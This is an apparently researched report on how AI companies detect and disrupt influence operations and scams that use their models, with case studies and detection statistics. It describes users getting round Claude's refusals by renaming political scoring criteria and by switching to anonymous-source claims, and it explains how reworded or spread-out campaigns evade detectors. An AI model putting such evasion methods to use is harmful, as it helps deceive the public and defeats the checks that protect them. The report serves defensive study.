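Seven of those nine cases began with Anthropic's own detection systems or with investigations already under way, though the company rarely says what first looked suspicious. The eighth began with a tip from outside researchers, and the ninth with a warning from OpenAI about repeat offenders in Kenya. Investigators can also start from public material, as OpenAI did when AI-generated social media posts led it to the Burke Institute.

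The investigator then looks at what else the account has done. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a campaign it calls "Data Center Bandwagon", in which users asked for posts blaming new American data centres for rising electricity prices. Many Americans hold that view, but OpenAI staff explained in the talk that these users wrote their prompts in Chinese and worked Beijing office hours. The users also had ChatGPT edit reports suggesting that their employer, a private technology company, was working for provincial government bodies in China.

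Most such clues have an innocent explanation. For example, a Chinese speaker who works odd hours might well be an Ohio resident worried about electricity bills. OpenAI says its investigators must think of the best innocent explanation and try to disprove it. They sometimes drop a case partway through.

If an account still seems suspicious, companies look for others connected to it. A reused script or a shared server can link accounts fairly directly, but companies have to combine weaker similarities statistically. They also search the public internet for text the model wrote. OpenAI once found six tweets generated by a single request, all posted on X by different accounts within about half a day. The most viewed got 155,000 views from an account with 800,000 followers, and the least viewed got 57 from an account with about 800, so the wording probably had little to do with the difference.

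Investigators who find the generated text in public can confirm that somebody used it and see which accounts belong to the operation. They can't always tell who is in charge, because they may be able to name the user or the user's employer without knowing who paid for the work.

At OpenAI, the investigator then presents the evidence to colleagues and needs internal approval before acting. The company bans the accounts and may send other companies indicators, details such as web addresses and account names that can help them find the same people. In 2024 OpenAI told Meta about a Cambodian scam centre that was using ChatGPT to write flirtatious comments for Facebook and other sites. Meta took down far more than OpenAI had reported, and the indicators it sent back led OpenAI to more scam centres.

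A ban can seriously disrupt an operation that depends heavily on one provider. One campaign that OpenAI banned in 2024 seemed to be running hundreds of social media accounts through a single connection to its models, and the ban silenced all of them for about ten weeks.

### Why the provider loses sight of a campaign

A social network usually sees an influence operation once the posts are circulating, but an AI company may see it weeks earlier, while someone is still choosing targets and inventing fake authors for the posts. Anthropic says this often lets it stop an operation before it gets going.

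Once a user copies text out of the chat, the provider cannot see whether anyone edited it, which accounts posted it or whether anyone read it. To find out, Anthropic relies on public searches, press reports and data from other companies. The provider also sees only part of the preparation. One operator in Bangladesh had Claude write descriptions of pictures. Claude could not draw them, so another company's model probably made the images.

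### Seventy newsrooms with one owner

The largest network of websites in Anthropic's report had about 70 news sites that looked like independent local newsrooms. Anthropic traced them to one Claude account and to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The operators had Claude write new articles and rewrite real ones, sometimes giving the same story opposite political slants for different audiences. The sites published the articles under the names of invented journalists.

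A filter checking one of these requests would have found a request for a news story in a set length and format, with three or four links to other pages, which real publishers also ask for. Evidence from outside the chat made the pattern clearer. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. They also shared hosting that traced to a single operator.

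The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and promoted them with some 70 matching accounts on X and more than 250 fake commenters. Few real people seem to have responded. Anthropic says it caught the operation early, before it could build an audience, but the network had been running for at least eleven weeks. Its sites were already active in September 2025, and the report covers operations that the company stopped from December onwards.

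Anthropic also suspects that one or more of the agency's clients had a stake in the Congo conflict, because 318 of the articles (under 4%) were about it and many early followers had ties to Congo. This evidence is thin, and Anthropic says it cannot confirm who the clients were.

### A radio station in Bangui

A Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, had Claude turn pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into daily material that reached people through an ordinary radio station, Radio Lengo Songo. Most of it looked like the work of a local journalist, so little in it would have triggered a filter.

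The lead came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner. It had found that Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. When Anthropic examined the account, the user's other requests revealed much more than the scripts did. Some involved employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The user also had Claude score the staff's articles against political criteria and recommend whom to fire.

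Claude objected to the political scoring, so the user gave the criteria neutral names and kept using them. The user also asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused outright, and the user switched to claims from anonymous sources. A filter might have caught the request to name people, but the daily scripts would still have looked harmless.

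The station broadcast the material daily, Telegram channels spread it, and local news outlets carried it. Anthropic does not estimate how many people listened.

### One person with 29 accounts

One person in a rural district, a supporter of the Awami League, ran the Bangladeshi operation. The party had lost power in the uprising of July 2024. This person rotated through 29 Claude accounts and used a program that always requested 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 image descriptions. The text was meant for livestreams aimed at villagers who had trouble reading.

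Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. Divided evenly, that would be only three or four batches per account, so none of the accounts may have looked especially busy. The fixed format was much more distinctive, and Anthropic lists it among the signs others can use to recognise the operation.

The operator was also careless. The program was called "fake_news_3.py", and the operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". A keyword list could have caught either phrase, but it would also flag a student building a tool to detect fake news. A filter given only one batch of Bengali headlines would have needed evidence that the events never happened.

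Anthropic found matching videos on several channels on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. It could not identify the channels that carried the full output, and it found no sign of an audience beyond them. It also found no proof that the party directed or paid for the work.

### Scammers have paperwork too

The Bangui user's staff contracts were more incriminating than the radio scripts, and the same is true of much of the office work that scammers give to AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam it calls "Date Bait", which very likely operated from Cambodia. The scammers targeted Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining with social media ads for a fake dating and escort service called Klub Romantis. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him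 to Telegram.

There, staff using ChatGPT took over alongside automated replies. After increasingly romantic messages, a "mentor" pressed the man to complete a series of paid tasks, such as putting down a hotel deposit or supporting his chosen girl in a competition. Finally, the scammers demanded one large invented fee, which they called the "kill". In one letter, they told a victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah to correct a fictitious data error. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at recent exchange rates it is closer to $1,200.

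Much of this would have reached a filter as advertising copy, flirtation or translation. The later demands for money were more suspicious, and OpenAI could see some of them because the scammers drafted or translated them in ChatGPT, or pasted them into it. Gressel and colleagues had thought an AI provider might never see this stage because people, rather than AI, would handle it. People did handle it here, but they used ChatGPT for help with their Indonesian.

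The daily reports were much clearer evidence of a scam, since they listed each victim, the staff assigned to him and his estimated "kill" value. A few users even identified themselves, for example by giving their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice. OpenAI does not say which of these clues it noticed first.

OpenAI's figures for the damage come mainly from the same paperwork, which suggests that the scammers dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI says it could not verify these figures, and scam workers have a reason to inflate the results they report to a boss. Yet elsewhere in the report, OpenAI describes the scam as "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month".

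### The research centre whose staff did not know

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two campaigns. In one of them, "Dark Clark", Russian operators worked to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. They used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior about what they had done. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material.

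To a filter, editing a progress report would have looked like ordinary office work. Together, the reports described a body called the Social Research Center, which the operators appear to have run through an invented woman named Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, explains that the centre presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It recruited local researchers, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

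These researchers wrote much of what the centre published, and did so in good faith. Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not have flagged their work.

The operators used ChatGPT for some of the deception, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Other parts took place largely offline. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the operators impersonated government officials and tricked schools into holding events that could serve as propaganda against Ukraine.

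Internal reports can therefore show a provider some of what it can no longer see once a campaign goes public. OpenAI similarly learned about China's "cyber special operations" from status reports that a user asked ChatGPT to edit. But propagandists, like scammers, have reason to exaggerate their results to impress their superiors, so investigators still need to look for independent evidence of those results.

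Antoniuk reports that some of the false claims spread far enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them. OpenAI also examined the reach of the campaigns that the accounts mentioned. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) says that stories placed in established media appeared to have reached more people than posts from fake accounts.

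### A think tank made of other people's work

In the Burke Institute case, by contrast, most of the evidence was on a public website. The ChatGPT accounts mainly produced short posts recommending the institute's articles, which a filter would have classified as ordinary promotion. The prompts were in Russian, though, and the users asked ChatGPT to remove any sign that a Russian had written the posts.

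OpenAI then checked 36 articles that the institute had linked to its supposed experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One, on migration policy, carried the name and photo of an Australian professor of food chemistry. Another referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", and Germans call that alliance of parties the traffic-light coalition, so someone had probably machine-translated the text from Russian. The site also ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia.

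The posts typically got few views, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI could not determine the role of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences.

### How the Breakout Scale works

Both companies rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised in 2020 for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, before he joined OpenAI. Its six categories measure how far an operation's content spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it.

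| Category | What it means | Cases with this rating |
|---|---|---|
| One | The content stays in one community on one platform | Kenyan political tweets |
| Two | It appears on several platforms but doesn't catch on, or catches on but stays on one platform | The 70 news sites |
| Three | It catches on with real audiences on several platforms | Burke Institute (lower end), Bangladeshi fake news |
| Four | It breaks out of social media into mainstream media | Central African radio |
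| Five | Prominent people amplify it | "Dark Clark" |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or carries a call for violence | None of these cases |

The Kenyan case began with OpenAI's tip. One user had Claude write tweets in batches of exactly 50 and asked that they sound like spontaneous comments from the public. Some praised a government minister for stopping an increase in electricity prices. The user did the same for shops, so a filter would have had trouble telling the political work from marketing. Anthropic concluded that the tweets reached no real people.

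By contrast, Bot Mutiny reports that "Dark Clark" was the first Category Five operation that OpenAI had disrupted. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description, "most complex", in its headline.

The ratings depend on judgment, and the two companies seem to apply them slightly differently. OpenAI has described the low end of Category Two as activity on several platforms with little evidence that real people picked it up. That description fits the Bangladeshi operation fairly well, but Anthropic put the operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels.

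Ratings within Anthropic's report are also hard to compare. The report put an Iranian opposition network in Category Two because its content stayed within the network's own outlets and their supporters, even though those outlets included television and satellite radio. The station in Bangui was Wagner's own creation too, but other local outlets carried its stories, which may explain its Category Four rating.

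Even a correct rating doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. The scale covers only influence operations, so "Date Bait" has no rating, however much its victims lost.

### What outsiders can confirm

Nobody outside the companies can read the banned accounts' conversations, so the public has to trust the companies about what the users typed, where they connected from and how the accounts were linked. Some of the numbers are even less reliable because they come from the people running the operations. In a Malaysian case, users built dashboards with Claude to track views and likes from about a thousand fake accounts. One dashboard showed figures in the millions for a senior official's account, but Anthropic says it cannot verify those figures.

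Anthropic's report also contradicts itself about the reach of one operation, which it attributes to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The overview says that someone delivered testimony ghost-written with Claude in a live session of the UN Human Rights Council. The detailed account, which is safer to rely on, says only that this was the aim and that Anthropic cannot confirm whether the testimony reached its audience.

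Other evidence doesn't depend on the companies. Anyone can compare the Burke Institute's articles with the originals. All Eyes on Wagner had investigated the station in Bangui before Anthropic did, and Anthropic says the researchers independently confirmed who was involved. Their work is stronger support than a press report based on Anthropic's announcement, but it covers only the people and the station, not what those people asked Claude to write.

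The best confirmation of a scam comes from the authorities and the people the scammers impersonate. OpenAI describes a second operation, "False Witness", which posed as law firms and the FBI's internet crime centre to charge fraud victims for recovering their money. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms had publicly warned about it.

OpenAI did not say who ran "Dark Clark", but Antoniuk reports that the company saw possible links to Politology, which reportedly grew out of the influence network of Wagner's late founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin. A month earlier, Anthropic had connected the user in Bangui to the same organisation. The two companies reached similar views after examining different accounts on different continents, although both may have drawn on the same earlier research.

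Press coverage adds less than its volume suggests. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, attributes to OpenAI the claim that the Burke Institute was part of a pro-Russia operation. The October report also covers an Iranian campaign that placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen real publications under seven invented bylines. One of the publications had almost 2 million Facebook followers. Antoniuk points out that OpenAI did not name the publications, which makes it hard for others to check the articles or count their readers.

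AI companies can also have a stake in what they report. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI, which has sought money to build data centres, is not a neutral party when it exposes a campaign against them. But OpenAI was restrained in its report on that campaign. It did not claim that foreign propaganda was behind Americans' opposition to data centres, and it rated the two campaigns it described at One and Two. Some of the tweets had about three views, and one of the investigators suspected that he and Nimmo accounted for two of them.

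### What AI does in an investigation

OpenAI has said more than Anthropic about how its investigators use AI. In the June talk, OpenAI staff said they used to search for an exact phrase or image, because about 99% of the results from a looser internet search would be false positives. Now they give AI agents a rough description of what to search for. A further check filters out results that look wrong, and a person reviews the rest.

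One investigator has an agent search the data overnight and gets about five possible cases by morning. The agents look at behaviour such as the language of the prompts, the time zone and what users reveal about themselves. Investigators also use agents for research outside the chats. In the data-centre case, an investigator gave the Chinese company's name to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had it search Chinese-language sources and write a background report in English.

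The investigators said this makes them "orders of magnitude better" at detection, but they gave no figures. We therefore don't know how many of those five morning cases turn out to be innocent, or how many real cases the agents discard before a person sees them.

Anthropic says its systems are trained to detect signals from the planning and writing stages, and that it uses the habits of each operation to update its automated detection. In its nine influence cases, it does not mention Clio or the account-by-account summaries it described in earlier papers. Those tools may have produced some of the internal leads, but the case reports don't show how much of the work AI did and how much investigators did.

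## Can weak signals be combined to expose coordinated accounts?

Prompts in Chinese and activity during Beijing office hours, two of the clues in OpenAI's data-centre case, are weak signs on their own. But far fewer innocent users would show several such signs week after week than would show just one, so combining signs over time can help expose coordinated accounts.

### How weak signs add up

Suppose requests to write a message in the name of an invented person appear in 10% of a campaign's conversations and 1% of ordinary ones. One such request is weak evidence of a campaign, because novelists, teachers and game designers make them too, and ordinary users vastly outnumber campaigners.

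The provider can learn more from 50 conversations per account. If the sign turns up independently in each conversation, like a six on repeated rolls of a die, a campaign account will show it five times on average and an ordinary account 0.5 times. The chance of seeing it at least four times is:

P = 1 − Σ C(50, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ⁱ, for i = 0 to 3

Here p is the chance that one conversation contains the sign, and C(50, i) is the number of ways to pick i conversations out of 50.

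| Signs in 50 conversations | Campaign accounts | Ordinary accounts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 99.5% | 39.5% |
| At least 2 | 96.6% | 8.9% |
| At least 3 | 88.8% | 1.4% |
| At least 4 | 75.0% | 0.16% |
| At least 5 | 56.9% | 0.015% |

A provider that flags accounts with four or more signs would catch three-quarters of the campaign and roughly one in 600 ordinary accounts.

Each conversation with the sign multiplies the odds of a campaign, relative to ordinary use, by 10. Each one without it multiplies them by 0.90/0.99, which lowers them slightly. Four conversations with the sign out of 50 therefore multiply the odds by 10⁴ × (0.90/0.99)⁴⁶, or about 125. The same reasoning can combine different kinds of sign, since another sign, such as odd working hours, would have its own multiplier.

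### The novelist problem

A crime novelist who writes messages from an invented con artist might set off this alarm every day. After 50 such conversations, the provider has still learned only one fact about the novelist.

There can be many such people even when the average is 1%. If every ordinary user makes the request in 1% of conversations, 0.16% of them will reach four signs. If instead one ordinary user in 100 makes it in every conversation and the rest never do, the average is still 1%, but 1% of ordinary accounts will reach four signs. In a million ordinary accounts, false positives would rise from about 1,600 to 10,000, and reading 500 conversations per account instead of 50 would not clear the novelists.

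Different signs can overlap too. Someone who lives in Beijing is likely to write in Chinese and work Beijing hours, so multiplying the odds for each sign would partly count the same fact twice. A provider can reduce the problem by measuring how often the signs occur together in ordinary accounts. It can also look for another kind of evidence, such as a post published under a false name, which would be more informative about the novelist than another 50 drafts.

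People can also spread misuse over many sessions. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025) that monitors reading many requests together still miss some of it.

### Linking accounts that behave alike

Social media platforms and researchers can look for signs across accounts as well as within one. They build a coordination network, which links accounts whose behaviour is unusually similar. These accounts may never have interacted with each other (*Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, a 2024 survey).

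*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) sets out a general procedure. Analysts first decide what might look suspicious, such as sharing the same images or posting at the same times. They then measure how similar each pair of accounts is, remove the weak links and extract the groups that remain. Finally, they inspect the groups by hand, because similar behaviour need not be malicious. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that viral trends and shared identities also make people act alike.

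Sharing a rare item is stronger evidence of coordination than sharing a popular one. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) therefore multiplies the number of times an account used an item by ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. In an invented example with 1,000 accounts, a hashtag used by 500 of them gets a weight of 1.1, and a link shared by 10 gets a weight of 4.6.

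| Account | Uses of the hashtag | Uses of the link |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 0 |

The researchers compare two accounts by the cosine of the angle between their lists of weighted counts. The cosine is 0 if the accounts share no items and 1 if they use the same items in the same proportions. Without the weights, A is almost as similar to C (0.83) as to B (0.87). With the weights, A scores 0.97 with B and only 0.34 with C.

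Analysts then have to choose how similar accounts must be to count as coordinated. In *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020), lowering the similarity cut-off from 0.7 to 0.5 enlarged the Conservative cluster much more than the Labour one. The choice of cut-off therefore affected how coordinated each party's supporters appeared to be.

A single cut-off is also unfair to busy accounts. Two people who each use hundreds of hashtags will share many of the popular ones by chance. In data on a Cuban influence operation, Silva and colleagues found two pairs of accounts, each with a similarity of about 0.74. Chance would produce a match that close less than 1% of the time for the quieter pair, but more than 90% of the time for the busier pair.

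To calculate these chances, the researchers simulated accounts that were as active as the real ones but picked items at random, with popular items more likely to be picked. They ran 100,000 simulations for each combination of activity levels. A real pair's p-value is the share of simulated pairs that were at least as similar, so a small p-value means that random picking would rarely produce such a close match. The researchers calculated separate p-values for reposts, hashtags and links and multiplied them together for each pair. For each account, they then multiplied the results across all the accounts it resembled.

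The test covered nine influence operations that platforms had already identified. On average, the method scored a random account from the operation above a random comparison account about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Using only the strongest sign and the closest partner gave about 63%, so combining weak evidence helped.

The results varied widely, though. The method separated the accounts in a Venezuelan operation almost perfectly but scored 34% on one from Iran, where the ordinary accounts looked more coordinated than the operation's. It could not score about half of the operations' accounts because they had done too little. Silva and colleagues warn that the multiplied values are not true probabilities, because neither the signs nor the partners are independent. A value of one in a million therefore does not mean that an account has a one-in-a-million chance of being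 innocent, but the values can help an analyst decide which accounts to examine first.

### When every account has its own wording

Copied text used to be one of the easiest signs of coordination to find, but a language model can now give each account a different version of the same message. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites recent studies in which coordinated accounts also varied their posting times and adapted their language to imitate genuine communities.

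In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how this affects detection on Telegram, where channels broadcast posts to subscribers. They collected just over a million messages from 195 public channels covering the Israel–Gaza and Israel–Iran conflicts. They then added invented campaigns of 5 to 20 channels to the dataset, without posting anything on Telegram. A language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each invented channel, plus one or four that pushed a fictional claim, such as a rumour about a new aid corridor. The researchers therefore knew exactly which channels belonged to a campaign, which investigators of real campaigns rarely do.

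The table shows how often each detector scored a campaign channel above a real one.

| What the detector compares | Easier campaign | Harder campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 100% (copied posts) | 36% to 53% (reworded posts) |
| Shared links | 100% (same link) | No better than chance (no link) |
| Posting times | 95% to 97% (within five minutes) | 42% to 54% (spread over six hours) |
| Similar wording | 86% to 93% (distinctive names) | 74% to 80% (vague claims) |
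| Similar meaning | 100% (four campaign posts a day) | 87% to 94% (one a day, vague claims) |

The last detector uses embeddings, as Clio does, to find posts from different channels that mean nearly the same thing. It caught campaigns that mixed English and Russian as easily as those in one language. It also allows for the fact that busy news channels inevitably publish similar stories, by dividing the number of matching posts c by the two channels' output:

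w = c / √(n₁ × n₂)

Suppose two news channels publish 2,000 posts each and have 100 matches, while two campaign channels publish 196 each and have 56. The news channels score 0.05 and the campaign channels 0.29.

Quiet campaigns were much harder to find than the scores of 87% to 94% suggest. Each campaign had ten channels hidden among up to 195 real ones. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found one campaign channel on average when the channels reworded one claim a day, and usually none when each channel restated the claim in its own voice.

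Catching 80% of the channels in that last campaign would also have meant flagging 16.6% of the real channels. The false positives included about 30% of channels with alternative views on geopolitics, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Channels that relay the same news agencies are the most likely to look coordinated, so a sensitive detector can flag some political communities much more often than others.

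Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulation in which a language model played 100 of the real channels. Every detector failed in it. The detector that looked for similar meaning scored at most 61%, mainly because the simulated ordinary channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as real ones. Some of these simulated ordinary channels also restated the campaign's claims, and the detector flagged several of them as members of the campaign.

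The researchers warn that real platforms may become harder to monitor as more people write with AI. Their simulation probably exaggerates this danger, since one model wrote for all 100 channels and real users can choose from many. But even without AI, persuaded people can be mistaken for members of a campaign, and similar wording alone isn't enough to distinguish the two groups.

### What accounts do

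In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) studied how accounts behave rather than what they write. They compared 99 Reddit accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran troll accounts, with about 12,000 ordinary ones. For each account, they recorded how often it started a thread, commented on one, replied to someone or waited, depending on what had just happened to it. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups by these habits.

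They measured performance with an F1 score, which is high only if a classifier catches most of a group and rarely includes anyone else, and averaged the score over trolls and ordinary users. The best behavioural classifier reached 94.9%, compared with 91.2% for one that read the text. The gap was much larger for new accounts. After three actions, a behavioural classifier scored 91.4% and the text classifier 74.2%.

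The trolls were identifiable early because they often started several threads in quick succession, while ordinary newcomers tended to reply to other people. Half of the trolls mostly started threads, another 31 mainly posted opening comments under other people's threads, and few trolls continued the conversation.

The classifiers consistently missed three accounts, which mostly replied to people. These may have been the operators' personal accounts, or Reddit may have listed them by mistake. The researchers also simulated trolls hijacking real users' accounts. When half of an account's history was genuine, behaviour was no better than text for detecting the troll.

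All of this activity dates from 2015 to 2018, before AI could hold a convincing conversation. The trolls may have avoided replying because each reply took a person time to write. An AI can reply to everyone, so a lack of replies may be a weaker clue now. The classifiers also learned from accounts Reddit had already found, and better-hidden ones may behave differently.

### Recognising the same chatbot twice

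An AI account may still have its own habits. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested whether ordinary conversation can show that two accounts run on the same model with the same standing instructions. Someone who receives scam messages on two websites could use such a test to link the accounts that sent them, without access to either account's records.

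The researchers had one AI talk to other chatbots about subjects such as customer complaints and negotiations. They trained a small language model to read the replies from two conversations and judge whether the same chatbot wrote both. The main test used instructions that were not in the small model's training data, and every pair of different chatbots shared the same underlying model, which made them harder to tell apart.

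With one conversation per chatbot, the judge ranked a matching pair above a non-matching one 77% of the time. This rose to 83% with 5 conversations per chatbot and 94% with 50. Combining weak evidence helped, but accuracy rose more slowly than it would have if the conversations were independent. A rough calculation that assumes bell-shaped scores suggests that five independent pairs would have reached about 95%. Accuracy probably rose more slowly because some instructions produce similar chatbots, which remain hard to distinguish however many conversations the judge sees.

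Having another model rephrase every reply lowered the score by ten points in a separate test, but using ten pairs of conversations raised it back to 94%. The method also worked fairly well on real systems, scoring 87% to 93% on five airlines' assistants after the researchers removed names and flight details. On conversations with suspected scammers, it scored 81% after they removed repeated messages that made the task too easy, though the paper's introduction gives 87%. Nobody confirmed that all of these scammers were AI, so the judge may partly have recognised human habits or shared scripts.

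A match is also weaker evidence when someone compares many accounts. With 50 conversations per chatbot, the judge could catch 76% of matches while wrongly linking 7.3% of non-matching pairs. A thousand unrelated accounts form 499,500 pairs, so at that rate the judge would wrongly link about 36,000 of them. Even a correct match doesn't prove coordination, because two scammers who never worked together could have bought the same ready-made chatbot.

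### The accounts that Reddit caught, and the experiment it did not

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to their draft report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), language models wrote 16 candidate replies to a post, another model chose the best, and an account posted it after a random delay. For some replies, a model first guessed the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

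The accounts often made up personal backgrounds. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) found in *How Far Did They Go?* that 43% of the 1,532 comments in a public archive claimed a personal identity or experience. One account posed as a rape survivor and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

According to the draft, 17% to 18% of the comments in the two most successful versions earned the award that users give to comments that change their view, compared with 3% of human comments. These figures leave out more than half of the posts, because users or moderators deleted them. The draft also states that nobody on the forum raised concerns that AI had written the comments.

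The experiment became known because the researchers wrote to the forum's moderators about it on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators told users on 26 April. Retraction Watch reported in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) that the University of Zurich gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The team later decided not to publish.

Reddit had caught many of the accounts, however. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* reports that Reddit removed 21 of the 34. A spokesperson quoted in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* said that Reddit had identified most of them before the disclosure. The moderators' statement, which the AI Incident Database preserves as *META* (2025), partly supports this. It mentions that the researchers' list included accounts Reddit had already removed,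 and it names 13 that were still active.

Yet Reddit's chief legal officer said the company did not know about the experiment until afterwards, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. So Reddit seems to have recognised individual accounts as fake without discovering the project that connected them.

A coordination network might also have missed these accounts. Their 1,532 comments appeared in 1,515 different threads, so they hardly ever joined the same discussion, and each comment answered a different opinion in different words. Commenting once and leaving resembles the behavior of the Russian trolls who mostly posted opening comments, but many real people also leave a debate after one comment.

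OpenAI and Anthropic may have been better placed to notice a pattern, since their models wrote many of the drafts, alongside an open model from Meta. The researchers needed 16 drafts for every post and probably reused the same instructions. But a debating club preparing for a competition might send very similar requests, apart from the invented life stories.

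## How many flags are wrong, and what happens after a flag?

Suppose a provider runs a detector over 100 million conversations in a month, and one in 10,000 involves misuse. If the detector catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations, more than 99% of its flags are wrong.

This happens because harmless conversations are so much more common. The detector flags 9,000 of the 10,000 conversations that involve misuse, and 999,900 of the 99.99 million that don't. Its precision is 9,000 out of 1,008,900, or about 0.9%. For any detector:

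precision = (r × s) / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

Here r is the base rate, the share of all conversations that involve misuse, s is the share of misuse that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. In this example, the detector wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 100. For half its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000.

Some real problems are more common than this but still rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency, such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts, according to MyJoyOnline. If a detector of the same quality were used to find those users, about 6% of its flags would be right.

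### Why a second check helps less than it should

The provider can check every flagged conversation again. The table assumes that each later check is as accurate as the first and that their mistakes are independent, so a harmless conversation wrongly flagged by one check is no more likely than any other harmless conversation to be wrongly flagged by the next.

| Number of checks | Misuse still flagged | Harmless conversations still flagged | Precision |
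|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9,000 | 999,900 | 0.9% |
| Two | 8,100 | 9,999 | 45% |
| Three | 7,290 | 100 | 99% |

Each check also drops some real cases, and after three of them the provider has lost 2,710 of the original 10,000.

Real checks are rarely independent. If the first check wrongly flags a crime novelist's dialogue, the second probably will too, because both check the same convincing threats. If the second check repeated 30% of the first one's false alarms instead of 1%, the two together would still flag almost 300,000 harmless conversations, and precision would rise only to 2.6%.

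Checks built on the same model are especially likely to share mistakes. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the company's classifiers as Claude models that are either given written instructions or fine-tuned. A second check by a Claude model may well misread the same conversations. A check that uses different evidence, such as other signs from the same account or a search for the text on public websites, should add more than another reading of the same transcript.

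Human reviewers judge differently from a detector, but they often read the same transcript, and they know that a machine has already flagged it. Reviewing a million flags at two minutes each would also keep about 240 people busy for a month, so a provider has to rank its flags or raise the detector's threshold before people see them. Both choices leave some misuse unreviewed.

### What a provider can do with a flag

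How accurate a flag needs to be depends on what the provider does next.

| Response | If the user is innocent | If the user is a scammer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the flag | Nothing happens | The scam continues |
| Send it to a human reviewer | A stranger reads private messages | Victims may pay while the case waits |
| Warn the user | The user may avoid the subject in future | The scammer learns what to hide |
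| Restrict some features | The user loses part of the service | The scam slows down or moves elsewhere |
| Ban the account | The user loses access unless an appeal succeeds | The scammer needs a new account |
| Tell the police | The user may face questioning | The police may stop the scam |

If a provider considers one wrongful ban as bad as leaving three scammers in place, it should ban flagged accounts only if more than 75% of the flags are right. A wrongful warning does much less damage, so warnings can make sense even when far fewer of the flags are right.

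Waiting for better evidence is also risky. A provider that suspects the man writing to Carol could watch his account for another week and become much surer, but Carol might send him money in the meantime.

Anthropic and OpenAI both use several of these responses. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* says warnings to developers who build on Claude depend on the level of violations across their whole account. This seems sensible, because one developer's account may carry messages from thousands of people. Anthropic may also put an entire organisation on hold for unusual activity, and members whose own accounts are in good standing can ask for a review.

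At OpenAI, trained staff examine flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how staff may dismiss a case, pass it on for closer review or decide that the user broke the rules. If OpenAI bans a user, it also tries to close their other accounts. Its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists severity and past violations among the factors that determine the penalty.

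Both companies let users appeal. Users can then provide context that another classifier usually can't, such as that the threats came from a novel, but the same company decides whether to believe them.

### What appeal figures can show

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months, according to its latest figures in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The earlier rows in the table come from *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and its January 2026 update.

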